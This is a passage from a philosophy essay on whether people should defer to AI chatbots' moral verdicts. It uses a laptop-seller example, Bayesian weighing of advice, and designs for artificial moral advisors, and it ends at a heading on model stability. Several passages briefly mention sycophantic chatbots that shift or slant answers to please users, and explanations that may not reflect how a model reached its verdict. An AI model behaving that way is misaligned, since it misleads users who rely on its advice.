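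The argument therefore assumes that there is a right answer, that the source is better than she is at finding it on this kind of question, and that the source's mistakes aren't much worse than hers. It also assumes that she has no way of spotting those mistakes that works more than half the time. The patient with the headache does have one, because advice to swallow cyanide is almost certainly wrong whoever gives it.

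Even with these assumptions, the numbers don't quite establish preemption. They show that she should side with the source whenever the two disagree, but she would also do this if she kept her own reasons and weighted each opinion by its track record, because the source's record is better. A defender of preemption can answer that people weigh opinions badly, especially when they stand to gain, and that someone who still considers her own reasons will usually give them too much weight. That is a good practical argument, but it depends on human weakness rather than on anything special about authority.

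*Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts that an authority's word preempts other reasons, but argues that Zagzebski, who models her explanation on Raz, ignores important differences between authority over action and authority over belief. One difference that seems relevant is that belief comes in degrees. The seller has to keep his promise or break it, but he can follow the chatbot's advice while only fairly confident that it is right.

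### Deferring to a superintelligence

Deference is most tempting when the gap in ability is very large. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that people should defer whenever feasible to the opinion of a future machine that is far better than they are at intellectual work, because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than theirs on most topics. He calls this the "principle of epistemic deference".

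Bostrom used the principle to help decide what final goal to give a superintelligent machine. He thinks people would probably fail if they tried to write down the right goal themselves. No ethical theory has the support of most philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong. Earlier generations accepted slavery and watched torture for entertainment, and Bostrom thinks people today are very likely making grave moral mistakes too. Giving a powerful machine a fixed goal based on current beliefs could make those mistakes permanent.

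He therefore suggests describing the right standard in general terms and leaving the machine to find it, an approach he calls indirect normativity. His main example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would grant his request without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was.

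The machine would make the same kind of inference for all of humanity, but with much larger changes. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The machine finds that he is acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. On Yudkowsky's view, the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

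Yudkowsky would let the machine act on its estimates only if it can predict fairly definitely what people would want and their wishes agree. He measures agreement by strength as well as numbers, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused preference held by 60%. The machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific outcome. If the results are too chaotic, an early version of the machine should shut down safely or call a programmer instead of guessing.

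This resembles wide reflective equilibrium, with a machine working out where everyone's reflection would lead, and it has some of the same difficulties. People may reach different equilibria, as Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations suggest, which would leave the machine little agreement to act on. Bostrom replies that the machine can leave disputed matters alone and act on what people still agree on, just as people with different favourite dishes can agree that food should not be poisonous.

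What people would want after reflection can also differ from what is right. Bostrom notes that coherent extrapolated volition need not be a moral theory, though someone could treat it as a useful approximation to whatever has ultimate value. In that case, the machine could mislead people by predicting their improved wishes badly, or by predicting them perfectly when the improvements had not brought people closer to the truth.

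Yudkowsky does not think people should treat each other this way. If Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would want on reflection and too inclined to interfere in their lives. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, recommends the proposal only to someone extremely confident that they can give a very advanced machine complicated goals. The proposal therefore does not justify a chatbot in overruling the seller by telling him what he would want if he thought harder.

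Bostrom's principle also generalizes too quickly from most topics to all of them. A machine could be far better than people at physics and medicine without being better at ethics. The *MoReBench* results are some evidence that skill in mathematics or coding doesn't carry over to moral reasoning. Even if a machine's moral beliefs were excellent, people would benefit from deferring to them only if it reported them honestly.

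### Better than whom, and on what evidence?

These arguments support the conclusion that a user should generally follow a machine's moral verdict if it makes fewer moral mistakes than he does on the kind of question he is asking, its mistakes are no worse than his, and he has good reason to believe both. The exception is when he has a reliable sign that the machine has made a mistake.

Whether a machine meets the condition depends on who is asking. A person who gets 30 choices in 100 wrong has reason to follow a chatbot that gets 20 wrong, but a person who gets only 10 wrong does not. It also depends on who else is available. If the first person has an aunt who gets only 5 wrong, he should ask her instead.

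Whether a user should defer to a chatbot depends on his evidence about its reliability as well as on how reliable it actually is, because he has to decide before he knows how good it is. Suppose he gets 30 choices in 100 wrong. He thinks the chatbot gets either 10 wrong or, if its training gave it a bias he can't detect, 50. If he considers these equally likely, he should expect 30 mistakes from it, so he has no reason to prefer it. If he is 80% sure it is the better kind, he should expect 18 mistakes (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50), and deferring makes sense.

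Sliwa thinks it is easy to get good enough evidence that a friend's moral judgment is reliable. We may have seen her judge well before, heard someone we trust recommend her, or asked her related questions and got sensible answers. It is a separate question whether we can get equally good evidence about a chatbot. This matters because Enoch's duty to minimise risk counts against deferring when the evidence is poor. A seller who follows a chatbot he has no good reason to trust also takes an avoidable risk with his uncle's interests.

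## The case against moral deference, to machines or to people

Suppose the seller did have good evidence about his chatbot, and knew that it gets moral questions right. Howell assumes this about his imaginary app, Google Morals, because he thinks something would still be wrong with relying on it.

Howell's example is Gary, who wants to do the right thing but doesn't trust himself to know what it is. Gary has no patience for moral theory and fears that studying it would only make him confidently wrong. So he looks up every moral question on the app and acts on the answer. He is less likely than almost anyone to wrong others, but Howell finds him troubling in a way he wouldn't if Gary were just looking up directions to a restaurant.

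The app is assumed to be reliable, so unreliability can't be the whole explanation. Howell also describes a man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie. He should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that view just because he once held it. This seems odd even if he has no particular doubt about his past self's honesty or competence.

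The philosopher Alison Hills (2015) gives a more everyday example in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*. If someone who knows about tax tells you that raising sales tax would be immoral, you'll probably ask why. You might think her judgment is excellent and still feel you should make up your own mind.

Perhaps moral thinking is everyone's job, and Gary is like a surgeon who operates with a textbook in his hand. But the surgeon chose his job, while Gary can reply that he never chose to be a moral thinker, that he is bad at it, and that the least he can do is act correctly. He also doesn't obviously lack autonomy, since he freely chose to consult the app.

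### Knowledge without understanding

Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by trusting a reliable source. Her influential objection, from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that they don't gain moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Her survey *Moral Testimony* (2013) lists six of them. Someone who understands why the seller should keep his promise can follow an explanation of it and put that explanation in her own words. She can infer the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and can do both in similar cases, such as a promise to a stranger. People mostly acquire such abilities through practice.

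Moral understanding helps with the next case. Even if Gary still has the app then, he has to notice that the case raises a moral question before he can ask about it, and Howell points out that noticing this takes a sophisticated moral sensibility. A seller who never grasped why promises matter might back out of a deal with a stranger without thinking there was anything to look up.

The other benefit is acting for the right reasons. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one out of duty and one out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right. He means well, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks his action lacks moral worth.

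Defenders of deference dispute this. In an example of Howell's, Sally and Bobby both learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, and Sally because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason, even though she learned it from someone else. Jones and Schroeter (2014) go further and argue that people can learn the reasons themselves from testimony and then act on them.

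*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* replies that testimony can give people moral understanding when it is cooperative and not mainly a matter of deferring. This is especially relevant to chatbots, which usually explain their answers. A seller who asks why, objects and gets a better explanation may well come to understand his obligation, but being able to repeat the explanation isn't enough. A quick check is whether he can judge a changed case, such as one in which his uncle is still looking at other laptops, before he asks the chatbot about it.

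Howell doubts that understanding is all that moral deference lacks. He imagines Sam, who has written one excellent dissertation defending utilitarianism and another attacking it. Sam can explain either side's verdict on almost anything but can't choose between them, so he asks Google Morals which theory is true. The answer is utilitarianism, and he concludes that he should take a healthy man's organs to save five people. Even if this is correct and Sam can explain why, something seems wrong with how he decided. Ursula has no theories and is bad at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Howell finds her very admirable, although she fails most of Hills's tests for understanding.

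Hills's objection to moral deference allows exceptions. She thinks people who can make up their own minds properly should do so, but that others may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She compares this to drinking. A temperate person has one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one shouldn't try to do the same.

The philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter shows how this could work. Peter lived in a housing cooperative and opposed sexism, but was bad at recognising it. When women in the house judged an applicant sexist, he often couldn't see why. According to a review in BEARS, an online service that reviews philosophy articles, he thought it irresponsible simply to trust them, and he eventually moved out. Jones thinks he should have taken the women's word, and Hills can agree because Peter had good reason to distrust his own judgment.

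The difficult case for Hills is a person who judges competently but less well than the source she could defer to. If she decides for herself, she may act with moral worth when she is right, but other people suffer from her mistakes, which seems hard to justify when the stakes are high. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, also questions whether ignoring reliable testimony would help people understand more. Relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad. Refusing to hear the answer doesn't in itself give a person any understanding, and she can still work out why the answer is right after accepting it.

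### Belief without feeling

Howell explains this by saying that beliefs held by deference are disconnected from the rest of a person's character. A generous person is disposed to give, feels good about giving and believes that she should give, and these dispositions support each other. Someone who only takes another person's word may get the belief without the other dispositions. Howell compares this to accepting an expert's opinion that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera while having no desire to listen to it. A man who learns from Google Morals that he should give to the needy may do so and feel only the loss of his money.

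The belief may also be cut off from his other beliefs, which makes reflective equilibrium harder to reach. If the seller knows that he should honour the deal with his uncle but not what makes the promise binding, he can't tell whether this conflicts with his view that employees may leave a job they have just accepted if they get a better offer.

Hills replies that deference isn't the only source of isolated beliefs. People can "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care much, or have an intuition about stem cell research unconnected to anything else they think. A belief taken on trust might fit well with a person's other beliefs, and accepting it could be a first step towards caring.

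An appeal to virtue also can't explain on its own what is wrong with deference. A person may defer because she cares about other people and doesn't want to harm them, which seems virtuous. We can't tell whether deferring reflects well on her until we know whether she ought to have deferred.

Howell largely avoids this problem by criticising the person rather than the act. He compares deference to using a flathead screwdriver when no Phillips is available: having the Phillips would have been better, but using the flathead was still right. He thinks young children have to defer, sociopaths often should, and normal adults certainly should in emergencies. When the stakes for others are high, his objection may still bear on Gary's character, but it doesn't give Gary a reason not to use the app.

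### An ideal of moral agency

Knutzen (2021) defends a more moderate objection in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*. He thinks there is a standing presumption that competent adults should think for themselves about morality, but that stronger reasons can override it.

One of his main observations is that moral deference gets worse the longer it lasts. Suppose a friend tells you that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction, and you believe it because she said so. This is slightly odd today, but much worse if her word is still your only reason in 20 years. But if she tells you how far arctic foxes travel, you can go on citing her for the rest of your life. Parents seem to share this ideal of moral independence. As well as telling a child not to hit Suzy, they ask him how he would feel if she hit him.

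Knutzen bases the presumption on several values. People should be able to justify their conduct to each other, and a vegetarian who can only say that her friend Sam thinks eating meat is wrong hasn't given much of a justification. She could come up with arguments if pressed, but they wouldn't be her actual reasons. Moral norms also bind everyone, and people who break them face serious blame, so it is better if everyone can see the point of them. And people who defer too much tend to become worse at moral reasoning. Knutzen thinks this ability is easier to attain than understanding in Hills's sense, so the case for using it doesn't depend on how likely a person is to find the right answer.

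His remaining argument is that societies need independent thinkers to correct their moral mistakes. For example, suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging some question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all defer to one source that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes much more reliable, but the majority is wrong 10% of the time instead of about 2%. This matters for chatbots because so many people can consult the same one.

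In practice, people often make the same moral mistakes, as they did in slave-owning societies, so the majority may be right much less than 98% of the time. A good enough machine could then be more reliable than the majority. But if everyone defers to the machine, nobody will be left to notice when it is wrong.

Someone could object that independent thinking also helps science, yet nobody concludes that laypeople shouldn't defer to physicists. Knutzen answers that most people can't contribute much to physics, whereas ordinary adults can grasp subtle moral distinctions and help improve moral ideas. This seems right when laypeople are compared with human ethicists, but it would be less convincing if a machine were ever as far ahead of most people in ethics as physicists are in physics.

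Knutzen agrees with Enoch that deference is sometimes required. If you have to decide whether to switch off a coma patient's life support, and reasonably believe someone else is better placed to decide, you should defer to them. But Knutzen rejects a duty to avoid every moral risk. Parents may raise their own children even when someone else would do it a little better, and he thinks people may likewise exercise their own moral judgment at some risk of error.

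The comparison with parents is limited. Children usually benefit from being raised by their own parents, which helps explain why we accept some parental mistakes, but the uncle gains little from the seller's moral development. The argument is stronger when the risks are small and thinking for oneself could prevent more mistakes later. Knutzen accepts that the presumption gives way when a person has to act, the stakes are substantial and a better judge is available.

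### What the oddness might show about morality

McGrath asks what we can learn about morality from our unease about deference. She presented the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and later developed it as a challenge to moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are such facts, some people should know more of them than others and be able to pass them on, as they do with facts about geography. If it still seems wrong to believe them on someone's word, perhaps morality isn't like geography.

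A simple subjectivist, who thinks that what is right for a person depends on that person's own attitudes, can easily explain why moral deference seems wrong. A friend who tells you that boxing is wrong is telling you about her attitudes, and yours may be different. But as Hills points out, this makes moral truth relative to each person, which few people want to accept. More sophisticated theories can avoid that result and allow for moral knowledge, but then, like realism, they have to explain why people shouldn't pass that knowledge on. The difficulty of explaining what is wrong with moral deference therefore counts less against realism than it first seems to.

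Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral deference and deference to an epistemic peer*, offer an explanation that realists can accept. They think moral deference seems suspicious for the same reason that it seems suspicious to defer to an epistemic peer, someone about as well placed to judge as you are. If two equally good students get different answers to a sum, neither should just adopt the other's. On this explanation, the suspicion shouldn't extend to a machine known to be a much better judge. Howell would object that Gary still seems odd even though his app is reliable, but this may be because we find it hard to imagine knowing that an app is reliable.

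Other philosophers doubt that there is anything to explain. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, argues that moral testimony poses no distinctive puzzle, and Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, points out that people take moral advice all the time. Sliwa similarly attributes much of the oddness to the strange ignorance or bad motives of the people in the examples. Lewis (2020), however, examined several attempts to explain the unease away by finding equally troubling non-moral deference, and concluded that even together they do not cover every troubling case of moral deference.

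Unlike the other objections, McGrath's puzzle isn't a reason against deferring in a particular case. If simple subjectivism is true, other people's verdicts are weak evidence of what the seller should do, whatever the stakes. If realism is true, they can be good evidence, and he needs some other reason to ignore them.

### Does a chatbot testify at all?

A further objection applies only to machines. Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models produce "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech that is indifferent to the truth, whereas a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Landes and colleagues think this makes deferring to a language model particularly inappropriate, because its advice comes from statistical patterns in language and not from a commitment to truth or any other value.

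A chatbot's output may not even count as testimony. Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and that current AI systems probably have no intentions. Bell calls their output "pseudotestimony". If people may believe a claim on someone's say-so only because the speaker has vouched for it, the seller can't believe his chatbot on that basis.

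But people rely on many things that don't testify. They believe a thermometer's reading, though a thermometer doesn't assert anything or care whether the reading is true. Bell discusses work by the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who found that people also defer to sources that have no beliefs or don't communicate through testimony. Howell imagines a future brain scanner that can detect what an expert thinks about a moral question. A person could defer to the expert even if she hadn't told anyone her view.

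This reply shows only that lacking intentions doesn't rule a chatbot out as a source of evidence, not that its moral answers are good evidence. We know why the liquid in a thermometer rises when it gets warmer, and we can check the reading against another thermometer. Nobody has a comparable explanation of why predicting text and training on graded answers should lead to moral truth, and we have no independent measure of moral truth to check the answers against.

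A human adviser's concern for the truth also gives us some reason to expect her to take care, and we can hold her responsible if she doesn't. A chatbot's user needs other grounds for relying on it, mainly how well it performs. This objection therefore doesn't rule out deference either, but it matters more as the stakes for others rise, because poor evidence is then more dangerous.

Landes and colleagues note that the objection doesn't matter if a chatbot's reasons persuade the user. Their point supports listening to a chatbot's arguments, but not accepting its verdict on trust.

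### When someone else pays for the mistake

Most of these objections concern the person who defers, not how likely the answer is to be right. Gary may understand very little and have an underdeveloped character, but the beliefs he takes from his app are still as likely to be true as the app's answers. If the seller learns that working out the answer himself would be more admirable, he has learned nothing about whether he should keep his promise.

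The exceptions are the objections about evidence and about shared or future mistakes. The worry that a chatbot is indifferent to the truth directly affects whether to believe the answer it has just given. Knutzen's worries about moral reasoning and collective error are mostly about later answers, including other people's. Knutzen's worries would be more serious if relying on machines made people measurably worse at moral judgment.

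When a single decision could badly harm someone else, understanding the answer seems too small a benefit to justify a greater risk of getting it wrong. If the online buyer wants a reply tonight and the seller has good evidence that his chatbot judges such cases better than he does, the seller can follow its advice now and work out the reasons tomorrow. The objections of Hills, Howell and Knutzen apply much more strongly if he never works out the reasons and asks the chatbot again every time he makes a promise.

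## The middle view: machine advice as evidence and argument

The seller has options between obeying his chatbot and ignoring it. He can treat its verdict as evidence, like the opinion of a well-read friend, which makes one answer more likely to be right without settling the matter. He then has to decide how much weight to give the verdict. He can also judge the chatbot's arguments for himself and accept them if they are good.

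### Lange's argument for weighing

The philosopher Benjamin Lange defends this approach to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He counts a source as an authority for someone on a subject if it is much better placed than she is to find the truth about it and can and will help her do so, and if she correctly believes this. Lange thinks some AI systems qualify, because they find patterns in data that no person could find and, in some narrow fields, make fewer mistakes than specialists. They probably have no beliefs and no intention to communicate, but he takes this as a reason to reject definitions of authority that require beliefs.

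If a machine is an authority, the case for preemption seems to apply to it too. Lange replies that the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine.

One objection is that no authority considers everything. A patient may know something relevant that her doctor doesn't, and with a human doctor she may suspect this and speak up. With a machine that has an impressive record, she may assume that it has already taken her reasons into account and drop one that it hasn't.

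Authorities can also keep people in communities with bad standards. People sometimes get out by noticing that a leader contradicts himself or breaks the accepted rules of his field. Lange thinks AI systems show fewer such signs, and they can shape what their users read, which makes it harder to notice that anything is wrong.

His remaining objection is that preemption requires people to give up their own grounds for belief. A doctor who defers to a human colleague in this way can usually reconstruct roughly how the colleague reasoned. If she defers to a program that reads scans, she may be left with a diagnosis and no grounds for it.

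Lange concludes that a machine's output should be a "contributory reason", which the user adds to her own reasons. He turns this into a rule with four exceptions. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if:

- the question lies outside the machine's validated area;
- evidence suggests that the machine is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees; or
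- she has independent reasons that the machine plausibly did not consider.

If none of the exceptions applies, she accepts the machine's answer, and any reasons of hers that it has already considered make no further difference. This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests, but the rule also requires her to keep looking for exceptions. Lange counts this requirement as an advantage because it keeps experts' skills in use. It also supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy, whatever one thinks about responsibility or autonomy.

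### What changes when the question is moral

Lange writes about AI outputs in general, and most of his examples come from medicine and finance. Even there, he thinks few current systems meet his standard. The closest are narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation. A biopsy or the patient's decline will eventually reveal such a system's mistakes, but moral verdicts have no comparable check.

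His exceptions also apply much more often to moral questions. Nobody has validated a general-purpose chatbot on promises between relatives the way hospitals validate a scanner. On controversial questions, some comparably reliable authority will nearly always disagree. And the chatbot has only what the seller has typed. He may remember that his uncle once turned down a better offer for his sake, but not have thought to mention it.

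Lange suggests that a user who has such a reason can give it to the machine and ask for a new assessment. That is easy to do with a chatbot, but a sycophantic one may change its answer whether or not the reason is a good one. For these reasons, the seller will rarely be able to defer by default and will have to do the weighing that Lange's definition describes.

One of Lange's worries is less serious for chatbots, because the systems he has in mind often return a bare output, whereas a chatbot gives an explanation with its verdict and may describe the choice as difficult. But this helps only if the explanation and that description are connected to how the chatbot reached its verdict, and the study publicised by the Ash Center gives reason to doubt that they are.

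### How far one verdict should move someone

Suppose the seller thinks there is a 30% chance that taking the $300 is wrong. His chatbot then tells him it is wrong. Assume for now that the chatbot answers correctly 90% of the time, both when an act is wrong and when it is permissible.

Out of 100 choices about which he has the same doubts, the act would be wrong in 30, and the chatbot would condemn 27 of those. The act would be permissible in the other 70, and the chatbot would mistakenly condemn 7. Of the 34 acts it condemns, 27 are wrong, so he should now put the probability that the act is wrong at 27/34, or about 0.79.

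If the chatbot is right only 60% of the time, it condemns 18 of the 30 wrong acts and 28 of the 70 permissible ones. The probability that the sale is wrong then rises to 18/46, about 0.39, so he should still think the sale is probably fine.

The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If p is his initial probability that the act is wrong and r is the chatbot's reliability, his probability after it says "wrong" should be

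pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

Starting from 0.3, this gives:

| Reliability of the chatbot | Probability after it says "wrong" | Probability after it says "permissible" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.98 | Below 0.01 |

The seller is 70% confident that the sale is permissible, so a chatbot's objection should make him think it is probably wrong only if the chatbot is more than 70% reliable.

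A less reliable chatbot can still change what he ought to do. Suppose he thinks that wronging his uncle would be three times as bad as losing the extra $100. He should then keep the promise if there is more than a one-in-three chance that selling is wrong. The chatbot that is right 60% of the time raises his probability from 0.30 to 0.39, which is enough. Weighing is attractive partly because it lets him take a mediocre adviser's warning seriously without believing it.

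A single reliability figure is not enough if the chatbot errs more often in one direction. A sycophantic chatbot that can tell he wants the money might approve 95% of permissible acts but also 60% of wrong ones. Its approval should lower his probability that the act is wrong only from 0.30 to 0.21, but its condemnation should raise it to 0.77. Condemnation from a chatbot that tends to please him is therefore much stronger evidence than approval.

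The calculation also assumes that the verdict gives him new information. If he arrived at 0.3 partly by talking to the same chatbot yesterday, he would be counting some of its opinion twice. Similarly, once the chatbot's argument has changed his mind, a verdict that rests on the same argument should move him much less.

### Three designs for a moral advisor

Philosophers have proposed other kinds of artificial moral advisor besides a chatbot that gives a verdict and a few reasons. The proposals differ mainly in how much of the thinking they leave to the user.

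*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an AI advisor to help people live up to the principles they already hold. It describes someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. She has the right values but lacks the information and the time. The advisor would ask her what she cares about, gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fit her principles.

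They model it on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer," who knows every non-moral fact and judges consistently, without bias or emotion. Firth's observer gives everyone the same moral verdict, whereas their advisor tells each user what they ought to do given that user's own principles. Moral experts would add filters to stop the advisor from recommending killing or stealing. They could also build ready-made versions, such as one for Catholics who want to follow their church's teaching but aren't sure what it implies.

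This leaves the user to choose her principles and accept or refuse the advice, while the machine does nearly everything in between. If the seller enters "keep your promises unless doing so causes serious harm", it will advise him to sell to his uncle. That advice is good evidence of what his principle implies but very little evidence of whether the principle is right, so even a perfect advisor of this kind gives verdicts only as credible as the principles he entered.

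Giubilini and Savulescu reply that surprising advice will make people reconsider. Someone who enters utilitarian principles may be advised to give away most of her income. She could decide to give more than she had planned, follow a milder version of the advice, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and give it up. They see this as a way of reaching reflective equilibrium, both narrow and wide. This could work, but only when the advice is surprising, and a person whose bad principles match her intuitions will get advice she likes.

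Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this design leaves the user too passive. She can act on its recommendations without understanding how they follow from her values, so if the machine stopped working, she would be little better at making moral decisions than before. The design also doesn't encourage her to question those values.

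Their own assistant questions the user's reasoning without starting from any set of values or telling her what is right. She proposes a solution, and it asks, for example, "What makes you think that?" or whether she knows that two of her claims contradict each other. It points out factual errors, ambiguous words and invalid arguments, and tells her when her view departs sharply from common sense. It could also use sensors to warn her when she is too tired or hungry to decide well. She makes the final decision, and the assistant then advises her on how to carry it out.

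In the laptop case, such an assistant might ask whether the seller would accept the same excuse from his uncle, or whether he knows that his uncle has stopped looking. The seller would have to work out for himself what the answers imply. This is roughly the coherence test, with the machine doing the testing and the person having to revise.

Another reason Lara and Deckers withhold verdicts is that they don't think a computer can make moral judgments. They imagine a man who finds unfamiliar sea creatures that look like mussels and is about to cook them. If one of the creatures spoke to him, he might be moved to stop, but Lara and Deckers think a computer could respond only to features someone had specified in advance. They wrote this before ChatGPT. Language models don't work from a fixed list of features, so the example is weaker now, but Lara and Deckers' design doesn't depend on it.

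Keeping the assistant neutral is harder than they suggest. They want it to notice when a user appeals to everyone's happiness in one case and to respect for persons in another, and to press her for an overarching criterion that reconciles the two. Someone who shares Queloz's doubts about whether ethics is systematic would say she may not need one. If the assistant keeps asking for one, it is pushing her towards a particular kind of moral theory, even if it only asks questions.

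Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the Socratic design further. He argues that AI can be more effective than human teaching at improving people morally only if it aims to make them better at deciding reflectively, instead of influencing their behaviour directly.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Rage against the authority machines*. They argue that artificial moral advisors should be "inspiration machines", which help users see the point for themselves, rather than "authority machines", which invite users to defer.

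A source can inspire someone without being reliable or even serious. In one of their examples, Rahij has a running joke in which he tells his colleague Sonja that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises that she did make a mistake. She learned something from a remark made without regard to whether it was true, and the seller could likewise learn from a chatbot that produces text without regard to whether it is true.

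An inspiration machine can make statements as well as ask questions. The question "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can work as a command. A statement that steak is the right choice because it gives the most pleasure can help someone notice her own assumptions, if she treats it as a claim to examine. The effect depends on the user's attitude to the output, which designers can influence only indirectly.

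On these grounds, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai classify Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor as an authority machine and endorse the Socratic one. They also approve of a later proposal by Giubilini and others called iSAGE, a language model adapted to a person's past views and decisions. It would show her how her choices compare with her values and with the kind of person she wants to be.

Their case rests on wanting an advisor for moral enhancement, which they define as improving people's motives. They say that consequences matter less from this point of view. If the aim is to make the seller a better person, an advisor that makes him think is clearly preferable. But his uncle, who was promised the laptop, might prefer whichever advisor is most likely to get it for him.

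Recent work mostly favors treating machine advice as inspiration, at least in its stated aims. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports the view that AI advisors should help people reflect, not act as moral arbiters. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an advisor built from several language models and based on a theory of how people reach reflective equilibrium.

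### Where weighing goes wrong

The seller needs a figure for the chatbot's reliability to make the update, and he doesn't have one. If he thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be 60% or 90% reliable, its condemnation should raise his probability from 0.30 to about 0.56. If he thinks its reliability could be anywhere between 50% and 90%, the defensible answers range from 0.30 to 0.79, so he can't tell from the calculation which verdict is more likely.

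It also lets him cheat. Because he wants the $300, he may decide that the chatbot is 60% reliable when it condemns the sale and 90% reliable when it approves. His probability that the sale is wrong is then 0.39 if the chatbot condemns it and 0.05 if it approves, so he thinks the sale is probably fine either way. To avoid this, he would have to settle on a reliability figure before asking, which few people will do.

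*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a technology is a legitimate authority for a task when people understand well enough what it can and can't do. People understand calculators well enough for this, but it is much less obvious that they understand what a chatbot does when it gives a moral verdict. Bell compares choosing which AI "pseudoexperts" to rely on with choosing which human experts to trust. The seller may have to choose which AI to rely on before he can weigh any advice.

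He could respond by ignoring verdicts and attending only to arguments, as the inspiration view recommends. But he doesn't have time to think hard about everything a machine might say, a problem that Landes, Voinea and Uszkai recognize. In their example, Sonja laughs when Rahij jokingly asks whether she ran the right tests, but she has reason to check when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same thing. An inspiration machine therefore needs enough credibility that people consider what it says, but not so much that they stop thinking for themselves. The seller still needs to know roughly how good the source is.

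A bad argument can also be convincing. Suppose a chatbot can produce a convincing case against 95% of wrong acts and 90% of permissible ones. If the seller finds its case against the sale convincing, his probability that the sale is wrong should rise only from 0.30 to 0.31, unless he finds support for the argument that doesn't depend on how convincing it feels. He might check its factual claims or test its principle on another case. He should also ask for the best case on the other side, because an argument can contain only true statements and still leave out the most important consideration.

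Reasoning given with advice may even encourage the deference it was supposed to replace. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that when a model displays its reasoning, people are more inclined to see it as intellectually superior and defer to it. The seller might follow only half of a long chain of considerations and still accept the conclusion, because the machine seems to have thought about it more than he has.

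The Socratic design is open to this problem too. Lara and Deckers expect their assistant to be more persuasive than human advisers, partly because people trust machines with a good record. They also suggest that users would trust the software more if its personality were like their own. That would make its arguments more persuasive but no better. A decision reached this way would feel like the user's own, and Lara and Deckers think she would be prouder of it as a result. She would then have less reason to suspect the machine's influence.

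Finally, weighing doesn't have to reduce accuracy when a machine is much better than its user, though it can. If a machine is right 99% of the time, the seller should move from 0.3 to 0.98, which amounts to deferring. Someone who is 99.9% sure that an act is wrong should still be about 91% sure after such a machine calls it permissible. Weighing therefore explains why the patient with the headache should refuse the cyanide, without a special exception.

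People who feel 99.9% sure are often less reliable than that. If the acts she feels this sure about turn out to be wrong only 90% of the time, the machine's verdict should lower her confidence to about 0.08. Following the formula correctly would instead leave her nearly certain of an answer that is probably mistaken. For someone this overconfident, deferring to the machine would be more accurate, provided it is as good as she thinks.

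## How stable and coherent current models' moral judgments are

The seller assumes that his chatbot's verdict depends on the facts of his case, whether he weighs the verdict or simply follows it. If mentioning the online buyer before the promise would have reversed the chatbot's recommendation, its answer depends partly on the order of his sentences. Every view on deference therefore requires the chatbot's judgments to be somewhat stable.

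Instability also limits how reliable a model can be. Suppose a model reverses its recommendation on 20 cases in 100 when someone presents the same facts in a different order. In each of those cases at most one of the two answers is right, so across both orders the model gives at least 20 wrong answers out of 200. It is therefore at most 90% reliable on these 100 cases, and may be much less reliable, since its stable answers could be wrong too. This assumes that each question has a single right answer. If both options are permissible, neither answer is a mistake, but the model's recommendation gives no reason to prefer one option.

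### The same dilemma in different conversations

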